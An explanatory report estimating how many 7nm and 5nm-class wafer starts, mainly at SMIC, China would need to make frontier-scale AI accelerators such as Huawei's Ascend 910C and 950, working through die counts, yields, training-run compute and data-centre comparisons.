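# Wafer starts needed to produce frontier-scale AI compute on 7nm and 5nm-class processes

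## What a wafer-start estimate measures

An AI accelerator is a chip package designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its main component is made on part of a silicon wafer, a thin disc 300 mm across. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production. Chipmakers state factory capacity in wafer starts per month, while governments and AI companies mostly want to know how many accelerators can be made. Converting between the two requires some geometry, a couple of yield figures and care about what each published number measures.

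Converting frontier-scale AI compute (computing power on the scale that the leading AI laboratories use) into wafer starts matters most for China. US export rules aim to shut Chinese designers of powerful AI chips out of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. Those designers therefore depend on domestic factories, chiefly those of SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Comparing the estimated number of 7nm or 5nm-class wafers needed each month with SMIC's capacity helps show whether China could make frontier-scale compute itself. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the Hua Hong Group can now reportedly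 make 7nm-class chips too, though only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, layer by layer, by depositing material, printing a pattern on it and etching the pattern in. A packaging firm then cuts the finished wafer into rectangles called dies. The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology, and it determines how densely the fab can pack transistors onto a die. Names such as "7nm" label a generation and no longer measure any particular part of the transistor. SMIC calls its 7nm-class process N+2 and the denser process that followed it N+3.

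An accelerator's logic dies do the computing, and it usually also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply them with data. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, ordinary working memory. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a base (usually silicon) with thousands of fine wires connecting them. The whole assembly is called a package. Customers buy finished packages, and production figures should count those.

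People use "chip" loosely, as the research group Epoch AI warns, sometimes for a single die and sometimes for the complete package. No single die can be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in a package put several dies in it. For Huawei's accelerators, the difference is a factor of two. The Ascend 910C, its main product of 2025, has two logic dies of about 666 mm² each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that, according to government officials, TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. That is enough for about 1 million two-die packages, before any losses in packaging.

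### Why SMIC does it the hard way

Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls have kept them out of China. CSIS's industry sources say that the Dutch manufacturer ASML was about to ship some there in early 2020. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose wavelength is too long to print the finest lines of a 7nm-class chip in one exposure, so it splits the pattern across several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects any further gain in density by this route to reduce throughput and increase cost and risk.

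Still, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the NXT:1980, one of ASML's DUV models, can make 7nm-class logic and probably something denser, if someone ignores or subsidises the poor throughput and yield. A commercial foundry wants the most revenue it can get from each wafer. Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC gave Ascend only a small share of its capacity in 2025, since phone processors are much smaller, have higher yields and were better business. A government that wants domestic accelerators for strategic reasons can cover the loss, and the Chinese state could well do so. The market research firm TrendForce relays a report that central and local governments are pressing key chipmakers to expand domestic output.

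A subsidy can remove cost as a limit, but it cannot get more wafers through a full factory this month. The number of wafers is then the remaining limit, so the estimate counts wafers instead of dollars.

### Capacity, starts, output and accelerators

News reports use "wafers a month" for several different quantities.

Installed capacity is the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. OECD's *The chip landscape*, which draws on a database of over 1,400 fabs, defines capacity this way, regardless of the chips' type, their size or the share that work.

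FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter*, a trade publication for fab managers, defines wafer starts as the number of wafers begun in a particular period, but notes that people often use the figure to indicate a fab's size. So "20,000 wafer starts per month" may mean the fab's capacity or the number of wafers it actually starts in a month. These differ by a factor of two if the fab is running at half capacity.

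The number of wafers a fab completes can differ from the number it sells. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SMIC's third quarter of 2026, gives the company's capacity as 1.1168 million wafers a month, its utilisation as 97.3% and its sales for the quarter as 3.0337 million wafers. Utilisation here means wafers out divided by estimated quarterly capacity. If capacity was 1.1168 million wafers a month all quarter, SMIC could have processed about 3.35 million wafers and would have completed about 3.26 million, some 230,000 more than it sold. These figures cover one company in one quarter, and none of them is a count of wafer starts.

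Wafer counts also depend on the wafer size used as the unit. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) converts all wafer quantities to 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25, the ratio of their areas. The 1.1168 million figure is therefore equivalent to about 496,000 300 mm wafers. Outside estimates put SMIC's 7nm-class and denser lines at only tens of thousands of wafers a month, so most of the 496,000 are for older processes. The OECD also uses 8-inch equivalents, and cautions that its figures probably understate Chinese capacity because reporting there is late and not very transparent.

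Even installed capacity depends on which tools are counted. In December 2024, CSIS's sources said SMIC had enough DUV lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across two Shanghai facilities, when it was making about 20,000 7nm wafers a month. Some of those machines were for 14nm chips, but the sources said a lack of tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement was limiting 7nm expansion. A fab can process only as many wafers as its scarcest type of tool allows, so an estimate based on lithography machines alone can be several times too high.

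In its model of Huawei's production, which is based on memory wafers, Epoch AI assumes five months from wafer start to finished chip. If logic wafers take about as long, the accelerators that Huawei finishes in 2027 will come from wafers that SMIC starts between August 2026 and July 2027. This delay makes no difference if a fab runs at a constant rate, but it matters a lot if the fab is expanding, because the accelerators finished in December come from wafers started around July, when the fab was smaller.

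Counts of finished accelerators are the furthest removed from wafer starts, and estimates based on them can be too low or too high. SMIC delivers completed wafers to its customers or to packaging firms they choose, so its own figures don't cover finished accelerators. For 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the single-die 910B. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 accelerators of both kinds combined, because it lacked the memory to finish more, so an estimate based on shipments would miss the wafers behind the unused dies. But some of those 805,000 contained dies from the TSMC stockpile, and counting them would overstate SMIC's wafer starts.

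### The equation

With the terms fixed, the calculation is short:

$$W = \frac{A \times d}{12 \times G \times Y \times P}$$

- $W$ is wafer starts per month, in 300 mm wafers.
- $A$ is the number of finished accelerators wanted per year.
- $d$ is the number of logic dies in each accelerator, which is two for both the 910C and the 950.
- $G$ is gross dies per wafer, the number of whole dies that fit on the wafer, working or not.
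- $Y$ is die yield, the share of those dies that work well enough to use.
- $P$ is packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that work after the good dies and the memory are joined.

The numerator is the number of logic dies in a year's accelerators. In the denominator, $G \times Y \times P$ is the number of dies from each wafer that end up in a working accelerator, and the 12 converts the yearly figure to a monthly one. It is often easier to use good packages per wafer, which is $G \times Y \times P$ divided by $d$.

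CSIS supplies all the inputs needed to estimate the wafer starts for one million Ascend 910Cs a year. Its figures, all from early 2025, are about 80 gross dies per wafer, a die yield of 20% and a packaging yield of 75%. Each is open to dispute, the die yield most of all. With these figures, 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer work, enough for 8 packages of two dies each. Two of the packages fail in assembly, which wastes their four good dies and memory and leaves 6 accelerators per wafer.

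At 6 good packages per wafer, a million accelerators need about 167,000 wafers a year, or about 13,900 wafer starts a month. The same requirement is about 31,000 a month in the 8-inch equivalents that SMIC uses in its accounts.

CSIS calculated in the other direction, from wafers to accelerators. It supposed that SMIC used 50,000 wafers a month only for the 910C, which it thought unlikely. That would yield 4 million dies a month, 800,000 of them good, enough for 400,000 accelerators. CSIS noted that packaging would reduce this number but did not include that loss. Applying the 75% packaging yield gives 300,000 accelerators a month, or 3.6 million a year, which is again 6 per wafer.

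The equation only multiplies and divides, so an input that is off by a factor of two puts the answer off by a factor of two. A die yield of 40% instead of 20% would halve the requirement to about 6,900 wafers a month. Mistaking dies for accelerators would wrongly halve it as well, and leaving out packaging losses would lower it to about 10,400. These changes are large for a figure stated as precisely as 13,900, which is best read as "in the low tens of thousands at most, if the yields are right".

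The equation assumes a steady rate of wafer starts all year, with no allowance for the months when a new line is still filling up. It also assumes that every wafer started is finished, whereas real fabs scrap some; if SMIC lost one in twenty, the 13,900 would become about 14,600. Finally, $W$ counts only the wafers used for accelerators. A foundry with exactly 13,900 wafer starts a month could make the million 910Cs only if it made nothing else, so $W$ should be compared with the share of SMIC's advanced capacity that is available for AI chips.

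The equation leaves out memory. HBM is made on different wafers, in different factories, by different companies (in China, chiefly CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer), so its supply sets a second limit. Actual production is the smaller of the number of accelerators the logic wafers allow and the number the memory supply allows. Epoch AI regards HBM as the binding limit on Huawei in 2026, and Patel and colleagues expected this a year earlier. When memory is the tighter limit, 13,900 wafer starts a month still yield the logic dies for a million 910Cs, but some of those dies go into storage.

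## From training runs and clusters to accelerator counts

The wafer equation starts from $A$, the number of finished accelerators wanted per year, so using it requires converting "frontier scale" into a number of accelerators. Frontier scale might mean enough to train one leading model (about 660,000 Ascend 950s), enough to fill the largest data centre (about 3 million), or enough to match the computing power Nvidia sells in a year (about 46 million).

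A training run or a data centre needs a stock of chips, which a lab can build up over several years and reuse, whereas Nvidia's sales are a yearly flow. If a country wants a cluster of 3 million chips within a year, $A$ is 3 million; if it can wait three years, $A$ is 1 million. But a country that waits risks falling behind. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, by the time a country has spent two years assembling a cluster, the largest runs will use about 25 times as much compute as when it started.

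### A training run

Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The number of chips needed depends on how many operations there are, how fast each chip performs them and how long the lab will wait:

$$N = \frac{C}{F \times u \times t}$$

- $N$ is the number of accelerators.
- $C$ is the total number of operations in the run.
- $F$ is one accelerator's peak speed in operations per second. One PFLOPS is $10^{15}$ per second.
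- $u$ is utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work on the model.
- $t$ is the length of the run in seconds.

For language models, a standard approximation puts $C$ at six operations per active parameter per training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, applies it to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of them (about 48 billion on average) for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so $C$ is about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or $1.0 \times 10^{25}$. The approximation leaves out several kinds of overhead, and Cunningham treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

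A much larger run might perform $10^{27}$ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision. An Ascend 910C has a peak speed of about 0.8 PFLOPS at that precision. Over the run, each chip performs $0.8 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so the run needs about 413,000 chips. With the Ascend 950, which has a peak speed of 0.5 PFLOPS, it needs about 661,000.

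A size of $10^{27}$ is, if anything, a little low for the largest training run of 2026. The leading labs rarely publish how much compute their training runs use. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at $1.3 \times 10^{27}$, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 the probable example, and expects $2 \times 10^{28}$ by 2028. The 2026 figure is an outsider's inference, but a year of fivefold growth from Grok 4 would give an even higher one, $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ by mid-2026.

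It is much too high for some very good models. Western commentators have called Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, frontier-class, but Cunningham estimates that its pre-training (the long initial stage of learning from text) took only $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham uses LongCat's figure of 35 trillion tokens, and the true figure could be a few times higher. Even so, a model "as big as the biggest American run" needs around fifty times as many chips as one "as good as K3", a larger difference than any uncertainty about yields is likely to make.

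| Training run, 100 days at 35% utilisation | Operations | Ascend 910Cs | Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Cunningham's estimate | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 9,900 | 15,900 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 207,000 | 331,000 |
| Worked example | $10^{27}$ | 413,000 | 661,000 |
| Largest of 2026, forum estimate | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 537,000 | 860,000 |
| Largest of 2028, forum estimate | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 8.3 million | 13.2 million |

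A lab short of chips can run them for longer. Extending the training run in the worked example from 100 days to 270 cuts the requirement to about 153,000 910Cs or 245,000 950s. But hardware and training methods improve in the meantime, so beyond a certain length of run, a lab would do better to start later with improved versions. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027.

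### How well Ascend chips train

The 35% is generous for Ascend. Huawei reported 30%, after tuning, when it trained its own Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors, about one seventieth of the number in the worked example. Larger clusters are harder to keep busy because all the chips must continually exchange updates, and one slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others.

Utilisation also covers only the time when the run is making progress. Cunningham allows separately for failures, restarts and communication delays, and assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. At 30% utilisation, the cluster therefore averages 12% to 22.5% of peak speed over the whole run. The worked example then needs 643,000 910Cs or 1.03 million 950s at 22.5% of peak, and 1.2 million 910Cs or 1.9 million 950s at 12%.

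DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also say that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out that "training" covers several stages, and that nothing public shows V4's pre-training ran on Huawei hardware. Much of the work in the later stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, resembles ordinary use of a finished model, which Ascend chips handle better.

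Meituan's LongCat is the best evidence on the other side. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without rolling the run back. It didn't name the chip but said each had less memory than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham infers that the chip was something like the older 910B and estimates that the run took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on the full cluster. If Meituan's account is accurate, a Chinese lab can keep a very large domestic cluster working for a month. But the run was about a hundredth the size of the worked example, and Meituan hasn't published its utilisation or failure rate.

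Few other labs have disclosed what hardware they train on. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found Ascend chips in the training documentation of only one other notable lab, Zhipu AI. Part of the reason is software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

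For a lab that has already solved its software problems, 22.5% looks like a fair planning figure and 35% looks like a ceiling. The R2 episode suggests that a lab that hasn't solved them may get no useful output.

### H100-equivalents

Data centres and national totals mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, based on the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The Ascend 950 peaks at 1,000 TFLOPS, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits, where the 910C reaches 800 TFLOPS and the H100 reaches 989, a ratio of 0.81.

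The round figures of 0.8 and 0.5 are accurate enough here, though 0.8 may slightly overstate the 910C's performance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists 104,700 910Cs and 7,700 910Bs at a Huawei site that it rates at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is at most 0.77 per 910C, even if the 910Bs contributed nothing.

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of a chip that supports the shorter format. DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit, which doubles the speed of an H100 but doesn't speed up a 910C, so for such a lab the 910C is worth only 0.4 of an H100. The 950 does run faster at 8 bits. If its utilisation held up, the worked example would need 331,000 of them instead of 661,000, fewer than the 413,000 910Cs. Nvidia's B300 is about 5 times as fast as the 950 at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits.

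H100-equivalents don't account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, about the same as an H100, and the 950PR moves only 1.6, yet both count as 0.51 H100-equivalents. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering users, and Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is only about 3 times as fast as the 950DT at that work. In training, he puts it at 8 to 10 times either the 950DT or the 910C. The GB300's rated arithmetic speed is only 5 times that of the 950 and about 3 times that of the 910C, so counting in H100-equivalents understates how many Ascends a training cluster needs by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.

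*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) reports a smaller shortfall. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, compared with about 80% based on its specifications. The difference between the 60% result and Cunningham's ratios probably comes from scale, since a test of a few chips doesn't include the delays and breakdowns that occur in a cluster of tens of thousands.

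### The largest clusters

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its latest ranking is below, with the number of Ascend chips that would match each site on paper.

| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910Cs | Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1.84 million | 2.95 million |
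| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 1.27 million | 2.04 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1.02 million | 1.64 million |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 0.96 million | 1.54 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 0.96 million | 1.54 million |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in August. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) attributes these to about 440,000 Nvidia processors, based on the owner's filing for its stock market listing. Each processor is therefore equivalent to 2.5 H100s, or five Ascend 950s. At Cunningham's training ratio of 8 to 10, matching the current site for training would take 4.7 to 5.8 million Ascends instead of 2.95 million 950s.

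These targets are uncertain and keep rising. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and that a whole data centre need not be devoted to one training run. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, for example. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, an Ascend cluster built to match today's Colossus 2 would be about half the size of the largest site by the middle of 2027.

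The largest known Ascend sites are far smaller than Colossus 2. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5.5% of Colossus 2's total. It draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, against 0.8 at Colossus 2, so matching Colossus 2's compute with the same chips would take around 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects a further building there in early 2028, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek is planning a new site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

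Outside estimates of these sites can be badly wrong. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. It hardly changed its estimate of the site's power but revised the presumed mix of chips, which now includes 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules.

Huawei also sells its chips in larger systems. The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs across 16 racks with a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. It provides about 307 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, or about 4,100 H100-equivalents. Matching Colossus 2's nominal computing power would take about 4,800 CloudMatrix systems or 360 SuperPoDs.

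Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on size, but a SuperPoD connects its chips differently from an Nvidia rack. In the Nvidia rack, every chip can reach every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024, and eight pods to a SuperPoD. Traffic between distant chips has to share links that may be congested, so how well the system performs depends on whether the software can keep most of the traffic local.

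McGuire estimates that Huawei will have made fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about its output. Together, the CloudMatrix systems would roughly equal one Colossus 2 as it stood in late 2026. Huawei also plans to link SuperPoDs into an Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* puts at up to 524 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). At 1 PFLOPS per chip, that is about 524,000 Ascend 950s, or 64 SuperPoDs. The SuperCluster would have about 18% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Convequity called it the most powerful cluster in the world, but was comparing it with the original Colossus.

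### A year of Nvidia's output

The most ambitious target is to match Nvidia's production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about four to one. In computing power, Nvidia's chips would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 0.88 million, a ratio of about 26 to one.

To produce 23 million H100-equivalents in a year, Huawei would have to make about 29 million 910Cs or 46 million 950s. Its estimated 2026 output across all models has the same computing power as 1.1 million 910Cs or about 1.8 million 950s. A year earlier, McGuire used different production figures and got a similar result, putting Huawei's computing power in 2026 at 3% to 4% of Nvidia's. The broad size of the gap therefore doesn't depend on one forecaster's assumptions, although both estimates rely on outside estimates of Huawei's production.

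Epoch AI projects nearly 100 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia for 2028, which equals about 200 million Ascend 950s. Huawei should be selling the Ascend 960 by then, and it is supposed to be twice as fast as the 950, so about 100 million would be enough. SMIC will make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so Epoch AI expects most of the extra speed to come from larger dies or more of them. The silicon needed would therefore fall by less than half.

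Nvidia is also only part of the American industry. Google fills data centres with its own TPUs, and Amazon's New Carlisle site runs on the company's Trainium chips. A country that matched Nvidia's output would still produce less new computing power than the United States and its allies.

A more modest national goal would be to match a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That would still take 4.6 million 950s a year, about three times as many accelerators as Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

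### Spares, experiments and users

A lab that bought only the number of chips given by the training formula would run short almost immediately, because some will fail and need replacing. The 40% to 75% range already accounts for time lost to failures, so the allowance for spares should cover only hardware that fails permanently. The 5% allowance is an assumption, but a mild one compared with the others.

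Before the final run, a lab tests designs and data on smaller models, and afterwards it does fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the whole programme's compute. The cluster can do the other work during the rest of the year, so the whole programme needs less than five times as many chips as the final run. A programme of $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations spread over 365 days needs 1.4 million Ascend 950s at 22.5% of peak speed, against 1.03 million for a 100-day run of $10^{27}$ alone. For a mostly domestic programme on the scale of Kimi K3, Cunningham estimates 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class for much of a year.

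Labs also need chips for inference, the running of finished models. How many depends on user demand, which varies enormously between labs. DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which is about 1% of the 1.4 million. Cunningham calculates that they could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. A lab with hundreds of millions of regular users would need far more, and a reasonable guess is that it would reserve as many chips for inference as for research.

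Adding 5% for spares and then doubling for inference raises the 1.4 million to about 3 million Ascend 950s, close to the 2.95 million that match Colossus 2 on paper. The agreement is partly luck, because the inference share is a guess, but it suggests that "one frontier lab" and "one record data centre" are targets of about the same size. The figure for national output needs no such adjustment, because Nvidia's 23 million already includes the chips its customers use for inference and experiments and keep as spares.

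### Processors and switches

Besides accelerators, a cluster needs ordinary processors (CPUs) to schedule the work and prepare the data, and switch chips to direct traffic between accelerators. Designers usually want advanced silicon for both kinds of chip, so making them can use wafers that could otherwise go to accelerators.

The CloudMatrix 384 has 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs, or half a CPU per accelerator, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. The number of switch chips has to be estimated from the network's bandwidth. Each 910C can send about 0.4 terabytes a second, so all 384 together can send 154. Suppose the network has two layers of switches and no bottleneck. The lower layer must then receive 154 terabytes a second from the accelerators and pass the same amount up to the upper layer, which must also handle it, for a total of 461 terabytes a second. If one switch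 chip handles between 1 and 3 terabytes a second, the system needs between about 150 and 460 of them, or 0.4 to 1.2 per accelerator. Including the CPUs, each accelerator therefore needs roughly one or two other advanced chips. The ratio may differ in a SuperPoD, whose layered network gives up some of that capacity.

These chips are probably much smaller than an accelerator's logic. If they averaged 200 mm² (another guess), they would add 180 to 340 mm² per accelerator, or roughly a quarter to two fifths of the 800 mm² in an Ascend 950.

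SMIC may not currently have to make any of these chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have TSMC make the CloudMatrix switches, which it is stockpiling, and that TSMC has also made its data-centre CPU on a 5nm process. They expect that if TSMC closed that route and the stockpile ran out, making the networking chips at SMIC would significantly reduce the wafers available for Ascend.

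## Working dies per wafer: die size and yield

The number of wafers a country needs depends on how many working dies each wafer produces. That number is gross dies ($G$) times die yield ($Y$). Both fall as the die gets larger, because fewer dies fit on the wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. At the same defect density, moving from the 910C's 666 mm² dies to the 950's 400 mm² dies roughly triples the number of accelerators a wafer can supply, though each accelerator is slower.

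### How many dies fit

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives an upper limit. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 106 dies of 666 mm² if none went to waste. But rectangles can't fill a circle, and any die that crosses the rim is incomplete. A common approximation subtracts those:

$$G \approx \frac{\pi (d_w/2)^2}{S} - \frac{\pi d_w}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

Here $d_w$ is the wafer's diameter and $S$ is the area of one die. The second term, the edge loss, is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die with area $S$, so the formula removes one die for each diagonal's length of rim. Larger dies lose a larger share of the wafer to the edge because each incomplete die wastes more silicon.

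| Die | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ die area | Edge loss | Gross dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 177 | 33 | 143 |
| Original Ascend 910 | 456 | 155 | 31 | 124 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 666 | 106 | 26 | 80 |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 | 87 | 23 | 63 |

The formula ignores some silicon that chipmakers can't use. They leave narrow lanes between the dies for the saw that cuts the wafer, and the outermost few millimetres of a wafer rarely produce good circuits. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, allowed for 0.1 mm lanes and a 3 mm unusable rim when it counted dies for the original Ascend 910. It got 120, compared with 124 from the formula.

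With the same allowances, a grid layout fits 76, 80 or 85 complete 910B dies on a wafer, depending on how the grid is positioned. For a square 400 mm² die, the count is between 137 and 148. The formula's results of 80 and 143 are therefore accurate to within several per cent, and CSIS also arrived at roughly 80 for the 910B. This error is small compared with the disagreement over yield, where estimates differ by a factor of two.

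A single die can't be larger than 858 mm² because the lithography machine prints the wafer one rectangular field at a time, and the largest field is 26 by 33 mm. Nvidia's H100 is nearly that large. That size is practical on TSMC's process, which has few defects, but it would be about the worst choice for SMIC, whose process has more.

### The dies inside Huawei's accelerators

The 666 mm² figure is a measurement of the 910B's compute die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes bare-die photographs, published by an enthusiast called Kurnalsalts, that show the die is 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm². It has 25 AI cores, the repeated blocks that do most of the arithmetic. The original 910, which TSMC made, had 32 cores on a die of 14.6 by 31.25 mm, so the 910B's die is 46% larger but has 22% fewer cores.

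Some of the extra area is memory. CSET found that Huawei had enlarged the cache shared by the whole chip from 32 MB to 192 MB. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives the size of the cache blocks on the Kirin 9020, a phone chip that SMIC makes on N+2. At the same density, another 160 MB would take about 61 mm². Removing seven cores of the original size would save 40 mm², so most of the 209 mm² increase remains unexplained. Tom's Hardware thinks SMIC's process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's did, which seems likely, although CSET also found that each core had gained an extra vector unit.

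On CSET's like-for-like accounting, peak speed rose from 340 TFLOPS on the original 910 to 400 on the 910B, but die area grew proportionally more. Each square millimetre of the 910B therefore does about a fifth less computing, despite a faster clock, so the same amount of computing takes more wafers.

The evidence for the 950's 400 mm² dies is weaker. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since it would now depend much more on SMIC. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows two compute dies in the middle, beside what look like input-output dies, which handle data moving in and out of the package. TSMC made the original 910's input-output die on an older 16nm process, according to CSET. If Huawei has done something similar with the 950, those dies don't use wafers from SMIC's advanced lines.

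Convequity disagreed, judging that the 950PR had a single compute die. A single 400 mm² die would double this section's estimate of accelerators per wafer, while a single 800 mm² die would greatly reduce it. Epoch AI's reading is the better basis for a calculation because it is supported by a photograph, though an unconfirmed one.

Choosing two small dies instead of one large one fits the recommendation in TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question*, which argues that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging would give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

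### From defects to yield

A defect might be a speck of dust, a broken wire or a short circuit between two neighbouring wires. The simplest yield model supposes that these defects fall on the wafer at random, each independently of the others, and that any one of them kills the die it lands on. Imagine dividing a die into a very large number of tiny squares, each with the same minute chance of a defect. The die works only if every square is clean, and multiplying all those chances together gives the Poisson model:

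$$Y = e^{-S D}$$

$D$ is the defect density in defects per cm², and $S$ is now in cm², so $S$ is 6.66 for the 910B's die. $SD$ is the average number of defects per die.

Suppose the 910B dies made by SMIC have an average of 1.6 defects each. Because defects fall at random, about 20% of dies have none, 32% have one, 26% have two and 22% have three or more. If the defects were spread evenly, every die would have at least one. On a wafer of 80 dies, the random distribution gives about 16 dies with no defects and 26 with one.

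Yield falls exponentially with die area. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 50% on a small die yields 25% on one twice the size. If Huawei had put the 950's logic on a single 800 mm² die, and 1.6 defects per 910B die is right, only about 15% of those dies would work. A wafer holds 65 of them, which would give 9 or 10 accelerators before any assembly losses. Using two 400 mm² dies allows about 27, because each defect ruins 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800.

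CSIS reports that around 2020, on TSMC's 7nm process, 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects, while Apple's A12 phone processor yielded over 90%. These figures allow a rough check of the Poisson model. For Nvidia's 826 mm² A100, a 41.5% yield implies a defect density of about 0.11 per cm². At that density, the 83 mm² A12 should yield 92%, which agrees with the reported figure. But 41.5% is precise enough to suggest that it was calculated from a model, so the check may be circular. Sadi and Guin (2020) point out in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* that real yields are trade secrets.

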